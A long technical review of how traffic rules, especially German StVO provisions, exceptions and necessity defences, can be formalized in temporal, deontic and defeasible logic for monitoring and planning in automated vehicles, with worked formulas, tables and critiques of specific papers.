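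They found just over 160 relevant rules. About a quarter of these only defined terms, and the researchers formalized 111 others. The lawyers first clarified each term in words, often by breaking it down into simpler terms. For example, they defined "large enough distance" in terms of stopping distance, and stopping distance in terms of braking distance, speed and reaction time. They stopped at terms that the researchers assumed the vehicle's sensors could observe.

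The 111 rules needed more than 600 terms. Fewer than 60 could not be completely formalized, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. These terms left 38% of the formalized rules incomplete, because terms such as "endanger" or "generally" occur in many rules. The share of complete rules is much lower than the share of Chinese provisions that Sun and colleagues had called expressible (57 of 60), partly because Westhofen and colleagues counted a rule as complete only if its terms were completely formalized.

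For many of the open terms, they wrote two definitions, one that is certainly too broad and one intended to be certainly narrow enough. § 4(1) requires the safe distance "generally", which leaves room for exceptions such as driving in a convoy or starting off after a wait. The rule applies *at most* to vehicles outside a convoy (*generally-n*). It applies *at least* to vehicles outside a convoy at more than 10 m/s (*generally-s*). This gives two formulas for a single moment:

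- certainly kept: for every vehicle ahead, generally-n → enough-distance
- certainly broken: for some vehicle ahead, generally-s ∧ ¬enough-distance

Here is how they judge three vehicles that are all too close to the vehicle ahead.

| Situation | Certainly kept | Certainly broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a convoy at 20 m/s | true | false | Rule kept |
| Starting off in a queue at 5 m/s | false | false | Undecided |
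| On a free motorway at 30 m/s | false | true | Rule broken |

If a monitor can return "undecided", doubtful cases can go to a lawyer and nobody has to invent a threshold for them. But a verdict of "certainly broken" is reliable only if the list of exceptions is complete. Westhofen and colleagues note that nobody can list every exception to "generally", yet their narrow definition works only if no further exception exists above 10 m/s. Suppose another car cuts in just ahead of the ego vehicle at 30 m/s. The formula immediately reports that the rule is certainly broken, although Maierhofer and colleagues would give the ego vehicle three seconds to recover.

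The printed formulas also use the same predicate, *enough-distance*, on both sides, even though its definition is incomplete. One could split it in the same way. When both vehicles travel at 108 km/h, a gap below 11.1 metres fails even the most lenient calculation, and a gap of 54 metres satisfies the usual rule of thumb. A monitor could therefore report "broken" below 11.1 metres, "kept" from 54 metres upwards and "undecided" in between. In dense traffic, most recorded gaps would probably be undecided. A planner that aimed for 54 metres would avoid the dispute, but the gap would encourage other drivers to cut in.

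Westhofen and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the congruence problem. A formalization is congruent with the law if every term refers to the same things in the system as it does for a legal expert. For example, a lawyer may count a tram as a vehicle, while an engineer trains the camera software only on vehicles with rubber tyres. The car might then keep too little distance from trams, even though the formula and the legal advice are both correct. Requirements pass from lawyers to engineers, programmers and testers, and their meaning can shift at each stage.

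Westhofen and colleagues consider perfect congruence unattainable, so they give priority to ensuring that a legal expert would agree whenever the system judges a situation lawful. A monitor that never judges anything lawful would meet this aim, so a second measure is needed, the share of situations that the monitor leaves undecided or wrongly judges unlawful. Westhofen and colleagues also assume that the experts share one interpretation, which makes congruence easier to define but leaves out cases in which courts contradict one another.

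*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving (2024)* raises a more basic objection, which is that jurisprudence doesn't generally accept the formalization of law as permissible. The paper therefore does not claim that its method guarantees legal compliance. It bases its formalization on the four steps of a German legal analysis: state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw the conclusion. The methods for defining terms are limited when the law deliberately leaves a term open, which also keeps the legal system flexible. Careful work with lawyers makes a formula more likely to match a court's reading, but a law firm's approval does not bind the court.

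### A sentence pattern between law and logic

*Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* (Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, 2023) proposed a restricted form of English that lawyers and engineers could both read. Every rule follows the pattern "IF cause, you MUST effect, UNLESS exception". The causes and effects combine terms from standard vocabularies for road conditions and driving behaviour. A program would later translate the sentences into logic.

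The wording of the effect shows whether anyone can check it. "Make sure that" introduces a condition that a test can verify, such as a clear road ahead, while "be aware that" introduces one that no test can verify, because nobody can observe whether a driver or a system is aware of something. This distinction helps reviewers separate rules from advice, but it can also hide useful information. Rule 227 of the British Highway Code says that stopping distances at least double in wet weather and tells drivers to keep well back. The structured version puts the doubling after "be aware that" and makes "keep well back" a separate duty without a number, although the doubling could have helped to supply one.

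The language permits both vague and precise words. "Distance to Junction is sufficient" and "distance to Junction is greater than 10m" are equally valid sentences, but only the second can be verified without further data. The examples given for the language use vague words, requiring the road to be "clear", the gap ahead of the overtaken vehicle to be "suitable" and the speed near a pedestrian crossing to be "sufficiently slow". Someone still has to choose the thresholds, but a reader can at least see the vague words in the sentence, whereas a threshold in program code is easy to miss.

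Some of the examples also change the rules. Rule 236 forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The structured version requires drivers to switch them on if there is fog and visibility is seriously reduced, which turns a permission into a duty. Its ban on using them applies only in fog, so a driver with fog lights on a clear night breaks the Highway Code but not the structured rule. The pattern offers only MUST and MUST NOT, so Rule 162's advice that drivers "should" make certain checks before overtaking also becomes a duty.

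Finding these mistakes requires no knowledge of logic. A lawyer who compared the two versions of rule 236 would probably notice them in a few minutes. This is the best argument for putting such a language between the law and the formula. The sentences that Maierhofer and colleagues write for lawyers serve the same purpose without a fixed grammar. A fixed grammar makes automatic translation easier, but it also makes authors more likely to force a permission into a pattern made for duties.

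### Numbers from industry

Manufacturers could also agree on a safety model among themselves. The best-known candidate is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines minimum distances and how a vehicle must respond when a distance becomes too short. In the model, a vehicle that responds as prescribed is not to blame for a collision.

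For a vehicle that follows another at speed v_r, while the vehicle ahead travels at v_f, the minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2c)

or zero if the result is negative. Here ρ is the response time, a the highest acceleration of the rear vehicle during that time, b the deceleration it must then reach at least, and c the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The formula resembles the safe distance of Rizaldi and colleagues, but assumes that the rear vehicle may still be accelerating when the other brakes, and that it may afterwards brake less hard than it could.

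The table compares the two with both vehicles travelling at 108 km/h and c = 10.5 m/s². The RSS rows start from the motorway parameters of Maierhofer and colleagues, including their maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², and change one value at a time.

| Model | ρ | a | b | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s | 0 | 10 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| RSS | 0.3 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 16.0 m |
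| RSS, slower response | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 50.9 m |
| RSS, slower response, gentler braking | 1 s | 5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 142.8 m |

RSS supplies a formula for the safe distance but does not set the values of its parameters ρ, a, b and c. Depending on those values, it allows a gap short enough that it would earn a driving ban or requires one almost three times the usual German rule of thumb.

The prescribed response is well suited to temporal logic. As Maierhofer and colleagues mention, Hekmatnejad and colleagues encoded the RSS rules in STL in 2019 so that a monitor could check them. With the operators used so far, one can write the response for following another vehicle as

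G((¬safe ∧ P safe) → ((accel ≤ a) U[0,ρ] ((accel ≤ −b) U safe)))

When the gap first becomes shorter than d, the vehicle may accelerate at no more than a. Within ρ seconds it must start to brake at b or harder, and it must keep braking until the gap is safe again. This rule treats a cut-in like any other loss of distance, so no separate three-second exception is needed. However, it makes b hard to choose. If b is 10 m/s², every close cut-in triggers emergency braking until the gap is restored, which endangers the traffic behind. Lowering b to 4 m/s² makes the response gentler, but the vehicle then needs an initial gap that it could rarely keep in real traffic.

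When German courts apply § 4(1), they decide whether the driver could have stopped, and no statute refers them to RSS. A manufacturer could cite the model as evidence that it took care, but a court need not find that persuasive. Companies that sell driving software also have a conflict of interest if they choose the numbers that decide their own liability. A regulator could adopt RSS with fixed parameters, and the numbers would then get their authority from the regulator.

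### When courts disagree

In Germany, the transport ministry has the clearest authority to fix a number. It issues traffic regulations with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states. It could set a minimum distance for automated vehicles, as the StVO already does for the side gap to cyclists. The regulation on fines is no substitute, because it sets penalties for offences that other provisions must define.

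Courts can also supply numbers, as they did for overtaking lorries, but only once a case reaches them, so a manufacturer cannot ask in advance whether 0.3 seconds is acceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds ambiguous and even contradictory wording in the German rules on automated driving and warns that courts may have to settle their meaning. For the distance rule, a case would probably begin with a fine or a collision.

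Sometimes the rulings then conflict. *Sicherheitsabstand*, a guide from the legal publisher Haufe, reports that higher regional courts disagree about how long a driver must be too close before a fine is due. The court in Hamm required at least three seconds or a distance of 140 metres, but the courts in Koblenz and Oldenburg accepted even a brief shortfall. If *close* means that the gap is below the threshold for a fine, and the 140 metres are left aside, the two readings are

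- Hamm: G ¬G[0,3] close
- Koblenz and Oldenburg: G ¬close

A car that is too close for two seconds satisfies the Hamm formula but violates the Oldenburg formula. A car driving from Münster to Osnabrück on the A1 motorway passes from the Hamm court's district into the Oldenburg court's, so the same two seconds could have different consequences a few kilometres apart. MTL can express the disagreement exactly, but it provides no basis for preferring either court's reading.

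A cautious manufacturer would program the stricter interpretation. The vehicle would then comply in both districts, but it would have to keep a margin for measurement errors, since a single wrong measurement could count as a violation. A monitor that estimates how often a fleet would be fined would need both formulas and a map of court districts.

A later ruling can also change the verdict on past drives, because it interprets the law as it stood at the time. Suppose a higher court decides that automated vehicles must keep the same distance as human drivers. Recordings that passed with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds would have to go through the monitor again, and every planner that used this value would need an update. Westhofen and colleagues want developers to record where each definition came from and which components rely on it. With this record, a manufacturer could find the affected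 formulas, training data and tests within days. If the 0.3 seconds were an undocumented setting, the manufacturer might not know which of its vehicles use it.

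## Exceptions written into the code

Even a formula with precise terms gives wrong verdicts if it leaves out the code's own exceptions to a rule. These exceptions are often layered. § 2(2) StVO requires drivers to keep as far to the right as possible. § 7(1) lets them depart from this on carriageways with several lanes if the traffic is dense enough. § 7(3) lets drivers in built-up areas choose their lane even in light traffic, but not on motorways, so a motorway through a city is an exception to the exception. Outside built-up areas, § 7(3c) lets drivers on a three-lane carriageway stay in the middle lane if there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane at least now and then. Esterle and colleagues noticed that this last exception creates a new duty to stay out of the leftmost lane. They diagrammed the whole structure but left the formulas for choosing a lane to future work.

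Other provisions suspend whole groups of rules, for example for ambulances on duty. Codes seldom state which of two rules prevails. Westhofen and colleagues identified about 160 motorway provisions, of which only about 1% set priorities. For the rest, they suggest looking for pairs of rules whose premises can be true together but whose conclusions cannot. If one premise is a special case of the other, the more specific rule is normally the exception.

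Suppose a code forbids crossing the stop line on red but lets drivers cross slowly, without endangering anyone, to make way for an ambulance with its lights and siren on. Let *cross* be true at the step when the ego vehicle passes the line, and let *amb* be true while such an ambulance is behind it. Without the exception, the rule is G(red → ¬cross).

### Article 34 as a rule about rules

In the paraphrase that Rizaldi and Althoff used in 2015, Article 34 of the Vienna Convention exempts priority vehicles from all traffic rules except Article 7, the ban on causing damage. They called it a "metarule" because it changes the meaning of other rules. A literal translation would be:

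for every rule r except Article 7: G(¬priority → P_r)

Here P_r is the condition that rule r imposes, and *priority* is true if the ego vehicle is a priority vehicle. Higher-order logic can express "for every rule" directly. In LTL or MTL, a program would have to write out a separate formula for each rule.

Rizaldi and Althoff added *priority* only to the rule on the rightmost lane, because an ambulance exempt from the distance rule, for example, might cause a collision and so break Article 7. This makes the exception much narrower than their own paraphrase. An ambulance that exceeds the speed limit on an empty motorway violates their speed formula, although it damages nothing. A literal version of the paraphrase would excuse the speeding and rely on the formula for Article 7 to detect a collision. The value of *priority* also doesn't change over time, so an ambulance on its way to an accident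 may still ignore the rightmost-lane rule when it returns to its garage without a patient.

In the test case, Article 34 as paraphrased exempts the ambulance but not the car in front of it, which isn't a priority vehicle. Extending the exemption to any car making way for an ambulance would release that car from far more than the red light. It could also exceed the speed limit and brake without brake lights. Since the formula for Article 7 forbids only contact, the car could speed across the junction and force other vehicles to brake hard.

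### Negated exceptions in the premise

The method that Esterle and colleagues published in 2020 adds the negated exception to the premise of a single rule:

G((red ∧ ¬amb) → ¬cross)

This leaves all other rules in force. It works here because the formula applies to the crossing at the moment it happens. The same method fails with a rule that constrains later behavior, such as G((red ∧ before) → (before U ¬red)), where *before* means that the vehicle has not yet passed the line. Adding ¬amb to the premise of this rule does not help if the ambulance arrives while the car is already waiting.

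| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| amb | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| before | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The car makes way for the ambulance at step 3, as the code allows. But there is no ambulance yet at step 0, so the premise is true and the conclusion requires the car to stay behind the line until step 5. The monitor therefore reports a violation. An exception in the premise prevents a duty from arising but cannot end one that has already begun. To end it, the exception would have to be in the "until" as well.

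Even the version that judges the crossing itself permits too much. While the ambulance is behind, the premise is false and the formula requires nothing, so the driver may cross at 50 km/h in front of a bus. The exception in the code replaces a strict duty with a milder one, but a negated exception can only switch the strict duty off. The milder duty needs its own formula:

G((red ∧ amb ∧ cross) → (slow ∧ clear))

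*Clear* means that no other road user is in the way. The three-lane exception has the same structure, so Esterle and colleagues needed an extra rule about the leftmost lane.

An exception to an exception adds an "or" to the premise. If drivers may not make way while a pedestrian is on the crossing, ¬amb becomes (¬amb ∨ pedestrian). The brackets are needed because "and" normally binds more tightly than "or". The premise of the ban on overtaking on the right, for example, ends with (¬built-up ∨ motorway). Without the brackets, the whole premise would be true on every motorway, so the ban would apply there even in dense traffic and in acceleration lanes, which the code exempts.

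### An alternative in the conclusion

In 2023 Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, put the exception on the other side of the arrow. With shortened names, their formula is

G((junction ∧ red) → ((at-line ∧ stopped) ∨ (priority-behind ∧ crossed)))

At a red light, the ego vehicle must either stand at the stop line or have crossed it with a priority vehicle behind.

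Moving a bare exception from the premise to the conclusion changes no verdict, because (a ∧ ¬e) → c and a → (c ∨ e) are logically equivalent, but it changes how many drivers the rule applies to and therefore the violation rate. Suppose 100 drivers meet a red light, ten of them cross to make way for an ambulance and nine others run the light. If the exception is in the premise, the rule applies to 90 drivers and 10% break it, whereas if it is in the conclusion, the rule applies to all 100 and 9% break it.

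The formula's conclusion is a more natural place to state what the driver must do instead. But Manas and Paschke require only that the vehicle has crossed, so their formula also accepts a car that speeds into cross traffic. The formula could also require the car to be slow and the way to be clear, with (priority-behind ∧ crossed ∧ slow ∧ clear).

The predicates cause further mistakes. Manas and Paschke left out a check for blue lights or a siren for brevity, so an ambulance that is only queuing also triggers the exception. They count the stop line as "in front" of the vehicle if the two are in the same lane and at most 1.0 metre apart, so the line still counts as "in front" just after the vehicle has crossed it. They define "behind" similarly, and if it uses the same threshold, the exception begins only when the ambulance is within a metre of the vehicle's bumper.

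The exception can also end too early. *Crossed* stays true as long as the vehicle is beyond the line, but *priority-behind* becomes false once the ambulance has overtaken. If the light is still red, a car that has pulled forward two metres and still counts as being at the junction then violates the formula, even though its driver has only waited there since.

### Four hand-made scenes

Manas and Paschke tested their method on scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenarios. They chose two exceptions: crossing the line on red for a priority vehicle, and stopping on green because a pedestrian is on the crossing. For each exception, they used one scene in which the ego vehicle acted on it and one in which it did not. They created the scenes in which it did not by editing the vehicle's positions in the scenario file, because recorded data seldom contain such violations.

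Once a second, the monitor reported which predicates were true. In one scene, the car crossed on red, the priority vehicle followed, and the light had turned green by the end. Manas and Paschke counted this as a correct use of the exception. In the edited version, the car stayed behind the line. They had not changed the priority vehicle's path, so that vehicle drove into the stationary car. They classed this scene as a violation.

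The printed formula does not support that verdict. A car standing at the line satisfies *at-line* and *stopped*, so it complies whether or not an ambulance is behind it. The formula allows the driver to make way but does not require it. A duty to make way needs another formula, for example

G((red ∧ amb) → F[0,c] ¬blocking)

where *blocking* means that the ego vehicle is in the ambulance's path. Like the time limit for returning to the right-hand lane, c would need a value that someone has authority to set.

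The test used two scenes for each exception, so it shows that the monitor can process the formulas but not how often it would misjudge real traffic. Evaluating one rule took about 2.7 seconds on average, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 37.5 metres. Manas and Paschke think this may be too slow for use while driving. They suggest checking exceptions only when a priority vehicle or a pedestrian is present. This saves time but depends on the software detecting any ambulance, and the tests assumed that it always does.

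The law also may not contain this exception. Manas and Paschke define an exception as a case where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, but they call crossing for an ambulance a "permitted driving rule violation". They cite Article 34 and § 35(5a) StVO. If Article 34 exempts only the priority vehicle, as Rizaldi and Althoff's paraphrase suggests, it can't by itself excuse the car in front. Without a written exception, the driver would be breaking a rule that still applies and would need some other justification.

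### Rules that defeat other rules

Defeasible logic lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one, so neither has to mention the other. *Traffic Rule Formalization for Autonomous Vehicle*, a paper by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, combines it with the deontic operators O (obligatory), F (forbidden) and P (permitted). Rule 140 of the Queensland road rules forbids overtaking unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. In this logic it becomes two rules and a priority:

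- r1: ⇒ F overtake
- r2: clear-view, safe ⇒ P overtake
- r2 ≫ r1

The arrow ⇒ means "normally implies". Rule r1 has no conditions, so overtaking is normally forbidden. If the conditions of r2 hold, the two rules give opposite results and r2 prevails because it is stronger. Rules called "defeaters" block a conclusion without establishing its opposite. In one example, motorcyclists may normally ride past traffic along the edge of the road, but a defeater blocks this conclusion for riders without the right class of licence.

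The notation closely follows the layout of a legal text. Rule 141 forbids overtaking on the left, exempts cyclists and lists four exceptions. One exception applies to riders who comply with a separate section on filtering between lanes. The prohibition, the exemption and each exception can become separate rules, which a lawyer can compare with the corresponding clauses.

For the test case one can write:

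- r1: red ⇒ F cross
- r2: red, amb ⇒ P cross
- r2 ≫ r1

This version shares the main fault of the temporal formulas, since r2 permits crossing at any speed. It also has a fault that they don't. If r3, which forbids driving onto an occupied pedestrian crossing, is added without being ranked against r2, the two rules contradict each other when an ambulance is behind and a pedestrian is ahead. Defeasible logic then draws no conclusion, so crossing is neither forbidden nor permitted, and a vehicle that does whatever isn't forbidden would drive at the pedestrian. Adding r3 ≫ r2 fixes this, but someone with legal knowledge has to decide on that ranking. The principle that the more specific rule prevails doesn't settle it, because neither rule is a special case of the other.

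Bhuiyan and colleagues tested their rules on 40 overtaking manoeuvres and asked ordinary drivers and experts to judge the same manoeuvres. Each of the eight scenarios had two clear cases and three borderline ones. The participants agreed with the program about 85% of the time in clear cases and 59% in borderline ones. The researchers take the lower figure as confirmation that the borderline cases really were borderline. It is also close to the 50% agreement that chance alone would produce if people chose between "legal" and "illegal", so these 24 manoeuvres provide little evidence for or against the formalization. The disagreement in clear cases is more informative, because those cases were designed to have obvious answers.

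### Time and open-ended exceptions

The Queensland rules have no operator for "until the ambulance has passed". Chan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, attach time intervals to the norms and let an interval begin without a known end. A vehicle can then reason about a duty that starts when it detects a siren, without knowing when the emergency will end. Their logic also separates the person responsible for an act from the person who performs it, which helps with rules about passengers. According to Westhofen and colleagues, Esterle's 2021 doctoral thesis started instead from temporal logic, using a defeasible form of LTL.

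In *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Sartor and Wyner write the British Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program translates into Prolog. Rule 171 requires a vehicle to stop at a junction with a stop sign and a solid white line unless an exception exists for that vehicle. Separate sentences state the exceptions, so the rule allows for ones that nobody has listed yet. One sentence covers emergency vehicles, and another covers any vehicle that has a "justification", which the vehicle itself supplies while driving.

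Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. If the vehicle doesn't detect the ambulance, it finds no exception and stays behind the line, which is usually the safer error. The vehicle is more likely to cross the line when it should have stopped, because the printed rule accepts any justification. Being late would lift the duty to stop, just as an ambulance would. The sentence on emergency vehicles also depends only on the type of vehicle, so an ambulance that isn't responding to an emergency need not stop either.

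Sartor and Wyner rely on a later check to catch abuse. Roadside cameras report the act, the vehicle reports how it perceived the scene and reasoned about it, and a program called the validator decides whether to impose a penalty. They say the law may give no clear guidance on passing a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle, and they treat letting such a vehicle pass as a possible mitigating circumstance. Their validator would record a violation and waive the penalty, whereas Manas and Paschke would report that the driver complied. Sartor and Wyner's framework was still under development, and they report no measurements.

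### When the law changes

Suppose that the legislature now lets all drivers turn right on red after a full stop. The encodings need different changes.

| Encoding | Change | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about rules | Add a flag for drivers turning right | The flag also suspends speed limits and most other rules |
| Negated exception in the premise | Add ¬(right ∧ has-stopped) to every formula that forbids crossing on red | A formula that nobody updated still forbids the turn |
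| Alternative in the conclusion | Add ∨ (right ∧ has-stopped) to the same formulas | As above |
| Defeasible rules | Add one permission and rank it above the ban | Nobody ranks it below the rule protecting pedestrians |
| Open condition for exceptions | Add a sentence stating that an exception exists | The sentence lifts every rule that contains the condition |

Adding an exception in LTL or MTL requires editing the existing formula, because a vehicle must satisfy every formula in the rule set. Another formula can make the set stricter but never more lenient. For example, a separate formula allowing right turns on red cannot override G(red → ¬cross), which forbids crossing whenever the light is red.

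Adding an exception takes only a small edit if a program stores the formula as a tree, as Manas and Paschke propose, with predicates as the leaves and operators as the branching points. Their red-light rule without the exception has four predicates, φ1 to φ4, and the program evaluates it in the order φ1, φ2, ∧, φ3, φ4, ∧, →, G. To add the exception for priority vehicles, the program inserts φ5, φ6, ∧, ∨ before the arrow and leaves the rest unchanged. Finding every formula that needs the new branch is harder.

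Defeasible rules avoid this search but need more ranking. Ten permissions and 20 prohibitions form 200 pairs, and somebody has to check which of them conflict, though most never do. The test that Westhofen and colleagues describe could find the conflicting pairs automatically. One could also combine the approaches by keeping the exceptions as separate ranked rules and having a program generate the temporal formulas from them after every amendment.

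### A police officer in the junction

Signals from police officers override signs and lights, so they suspend a group of rules, much as Article 34 does. Most rule sets, including the German intersection rules, leave out police signals.

The logic is not the obstacle. If *go* and *halt* are the officer's signals to the ego vehicle, two formulas cover the red light:

- G((red ∧ ¬go) → ¬cross)
- G(halt → ¬cross)

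The formulas for stop signs and priority signs would need similar changes. Evaluating the predicates is much harder. Recordings of vehicles' positions and speeds don't show whether someone raised an arm. On the road, the software would have to recognize the gesture, decide whether it was meant for the ego vehicle or the car next to it, and distinguish an officer from a pedestrian waving to a friend.

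An officer can also give instructions that no list contains, such as to turn around and go back. The premise of such a rule is easy to write, but its conclusion would be "do what the officer says", which can't be specified until the officer gives the instruction. For a monitor that works on recordings, the simplest sound approach is to exclude any period in which an officer is directing traffic. Otherwise it will report drivers for running a red light when they were obeying the officer.

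### Why "may" has no formula

An officer's signal to halt at a green light causes no conflict if the rule set treats green as permission to go. But the formula that Sun and colleagues used to test Apollo requires the vehicle to move on green, so a vehicle that obeyed the officer would violate it. To formalize this part of the law, they had little choice but to write it as a requirement, because LTL, MTL and STL have no direct way to express a permission.

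A temporal formula divides traces into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. A driver complies with "Drivers may cross" by either crossing or waiting, so a formula for it would be true of every trace and would impose no constraint. "Eventually cross" is too strong because it turns the permission into a duty. Temporal logic can therefore express a permission only by not prohibiting the behavior, which makes a deliberate permission look the same as an omission. For instance, the German intersection formulas allow a left turn across a cyclist's path only because they omit cyclists.

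Deontic logic can tell the two apart because it refers to more than what happened. Sasdelli's survey in the workshop proceedings explains that, in the standard version, an act is obligatory if it occurs in all ideal worlds, meaning those in which nobody breaks a rule, and permitted if it occurs in at least one. A recording shows only what the driver did, so it cannot show whether a lawful driver could have crossed.

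This extra expressive power also brings problems. Bhuiyan and colleagues describe a permitted act as one that is neither forbidden nor obligatory, but their formal definition requires only that it is not forbidden. Making way for an ambulance when the law requires it is therefore permitted under the formal definition but not under the description. Standard deontic logic also has trouble with duties that arise from a violation, such as clearing the junction after running a red light, because it defines duties by what happens in an ideal world, where nobody runs a red light. Sasdelli notes that defeasible versions handle such duties better. These duties are easy to write in MTL, for example as G(ran-red → F[0,c] left-junction).

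Engineers who stay with temporal logic can still test whether a rule set preserves a permission. For the ambulance exception, they would use a solver to look for a trace that satisfies every formula and in which a car crosses on red with an ambulance behind it. If no such trace exists, the formulas forbid something the law allows. If one exists, they can examine how the car crosses. With the formula by Manas and Paschke, the solver might well return a trace in which the car crosses at 50 km/h.

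## Breaking a rule to avoid danger

A driver who relies on a written exception has obeyed the code, because the code limits the rule. Another driver may break a rule for a good reason that no written exception covers, for instance by swerving across a solid line to avoid a child. Whether this second driver has acted unlawfully depends on general provisions outside the rule.

Countries draw this boundary in different places. Suppose a stopped van blocks its lane on a narrow road with a solid centre line. Rule 129 of the British Highway Code lets drivers cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle if necessary, provided the road is clear. The StVO lists no such exception for the solid line, so a German driver who crosses it needs a justification. Manas and colleagues use the same manoeuvre to illustrate a layered exception, which permits passing a stalled vehicle "with caution". A formula for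 German roads could include that exception only if someone with authority had first added it to the law.

If a car is approaching in the other lane, the ego vehicle can wait behind the van, cross the line in front of the oncoming car, or cross after it has passed.

### Necessity, waived priority and the pavement

For most German traffic offences, the general test of whether danger justifies breaking a rule is in § 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (Gesetz über Ordnungswidrigkeiten, or OWiG). An act is not unlawful if it averts a present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest, and there is no other way to avert that danger. The protected interest must also substantially outweigh the interest harmed, and the act must be an appropriate means of averting the danger.

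This provision doesn't help a driver whom the van only delays, because a delay is not normally a danger. If the van comes into view too late for the driver to stop, § 16 may justify swerving across the line while the other lane is empty. If the oncoming car is close, swerving endangers its occupants, and protecting an empty van could hardly outweigh that risk.

Conversely, § 11(3) StVO requires drivers who have priority, or who may otherwise proceed, to give up that right if the traffic situation requires it. Others may rely on a driver doing so only after reaching an understanding with that driver. In the example, § 6 StVO requires the ego vehicle to let the oncoming car through first. If that car's driver stops and waves the ego vehicle on, the ego vehicle no longer has to wait for the car, but it still may not cross the solid line.

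The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission raised similar problems in a joint consultation paper in 2018. They asked whether an automated vehicle should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, let an emergency vehicle pass or keep traffic moving, and whether it would be acceptable to program it never to do so. They also asked whether it could be allowed to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances police accept, or to edge through pedestrians who block its way, at some risk of injuring them.

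A court judges one driver's act afterwards, but a manufacturer has to settle these questions in advance, for its whole fleet, when nobody is in danger. Since § 16 requires a *present* danger, it is unclear whether a manufacturer that programs its vehicles to mount the pavement could rely on it.

### The German duty to stop and ask

Germany avoids part of the question of when a driverless vehicle may break a traffic rule. Under § 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG), the vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk state if it could continue its journey only by breaking traffic law. The committee text in Bundestag *Drucksache 19/29875* (2021) defines this state as a standstill at the safest possible place. Either the vehicle or its "Technical Supervision", a person who oversees it from outside, can initiate the stop. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres and sends data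 about the situation, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies if it would endanger people.

Behind the van, the ego vehicle would therefore stop, propose crossing the line after the oncoming car has passed, and wait for an answer. A formula for the duty to stop could be

G(only-unlawful → F[0,c] minimal-risk)

where *only-unlawful* is true if every way of continuing breaks a rule. The conclusion is easy to check, but the premise is not. If the van's driver will be back in a minute, the ego vehicle can continue lawfully after a short wait. If the van has broken down, it may have to wait for hours. The statute doesn't say how long a wait still counts as continuing the journey.

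Asking a person works for a vehicle that is already stationary. It takes too long for one that must swerve within a second.

### A robotaxi in the way of an ambulance

Stopping can itself cause harm. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) cites an Axios report from March 2026 about a Waymo robotaxi that blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a similar report from San Francisco in 2023. Wu and Lyu explain that a vehicle may have to yield to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep its distance from obstacles. In a partly blocked lane, no motion may satisfy all three requirements. A planner that treats them all as absolute then finds no solution and falls back on stopping.

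This is a plausible account of such incidents, but Wu and Lyu give no evidence of what the software in Austin computed. The car would also have blocked the road if it had failed to recognize the ambulance or had been waiting for a remote operator. The incident shows why a rule set needs a duty to make way, since a monitor with formulas only for speed, lane markings and following distance would have detected no violation.

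### Alternatives that never happened

One could add a predicate to the premise of each rule, as for a written exception:

G((solid ∧ ¬necessary) → ¬cross)

This formula is correct, but it leaves the whole problem to the word *necessary*. Under § 16, a definition would look roughly like this:

*A breach is necessary if it averts a danger and every available alternative either fails to avert it or does comparable or greater harm.*

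"Every available alternative" refers to drives that never happened. LTL, MTL and STL formulas apply to one trace at a time, and "always" covers only the steps of that trace. To search for alternatives, a program needs a model of what the vehicle could have done. The reachable sets of Irani Liu and Althoff can be used to settle part of the question, because an empty set means no lawful motion was available.

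Even if the set is empty, the harms must still be weighed to decide whether the breach was justified. In the example, a court might have to compare the certainty of damage to a van with a small risk of injury to the people in the oncoming car. A program would need a common scale for the two and a numerical threshold for "substantially outweigh". Engineers also cannot list the cases in advance, because § 16 ends its list of protected interests with "another legal interest".

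Researchers in motion planning now mostly ask which of the available motions breaks the least important rules by the smallest amount, which is easier to answer than whether a breach is justified.

### Minimum-violation planning

Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, wrote an early planner of this kind for cars. They extended work by Jana Tumova and colleagues, who had solved the problem for a system with a fixed, finite set of states. The car must reach its destination, and the planner may break four rules to get it there:

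| Class | Rule | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do not drive on the pavement | 1 per second |
| 2 | Do not cross a solid centre line | 1 per crossing |
| 3 | Do not drive in the wrong direction | 1 per second |
| 3 | Do not cross a dotted centre line | 10 per crossing |

For the rules with a penalty per second, the "level of unsafety" is the total time one would have to cut out of the trace for the rest to satisfy the rule, multiplied by the rule's weight. The planner adds the penalties within each class and compares routes lexicographically, starting with the highest class. It chooses the route with the lower total in the first class where they differ, or the faster route if they tie in every class.

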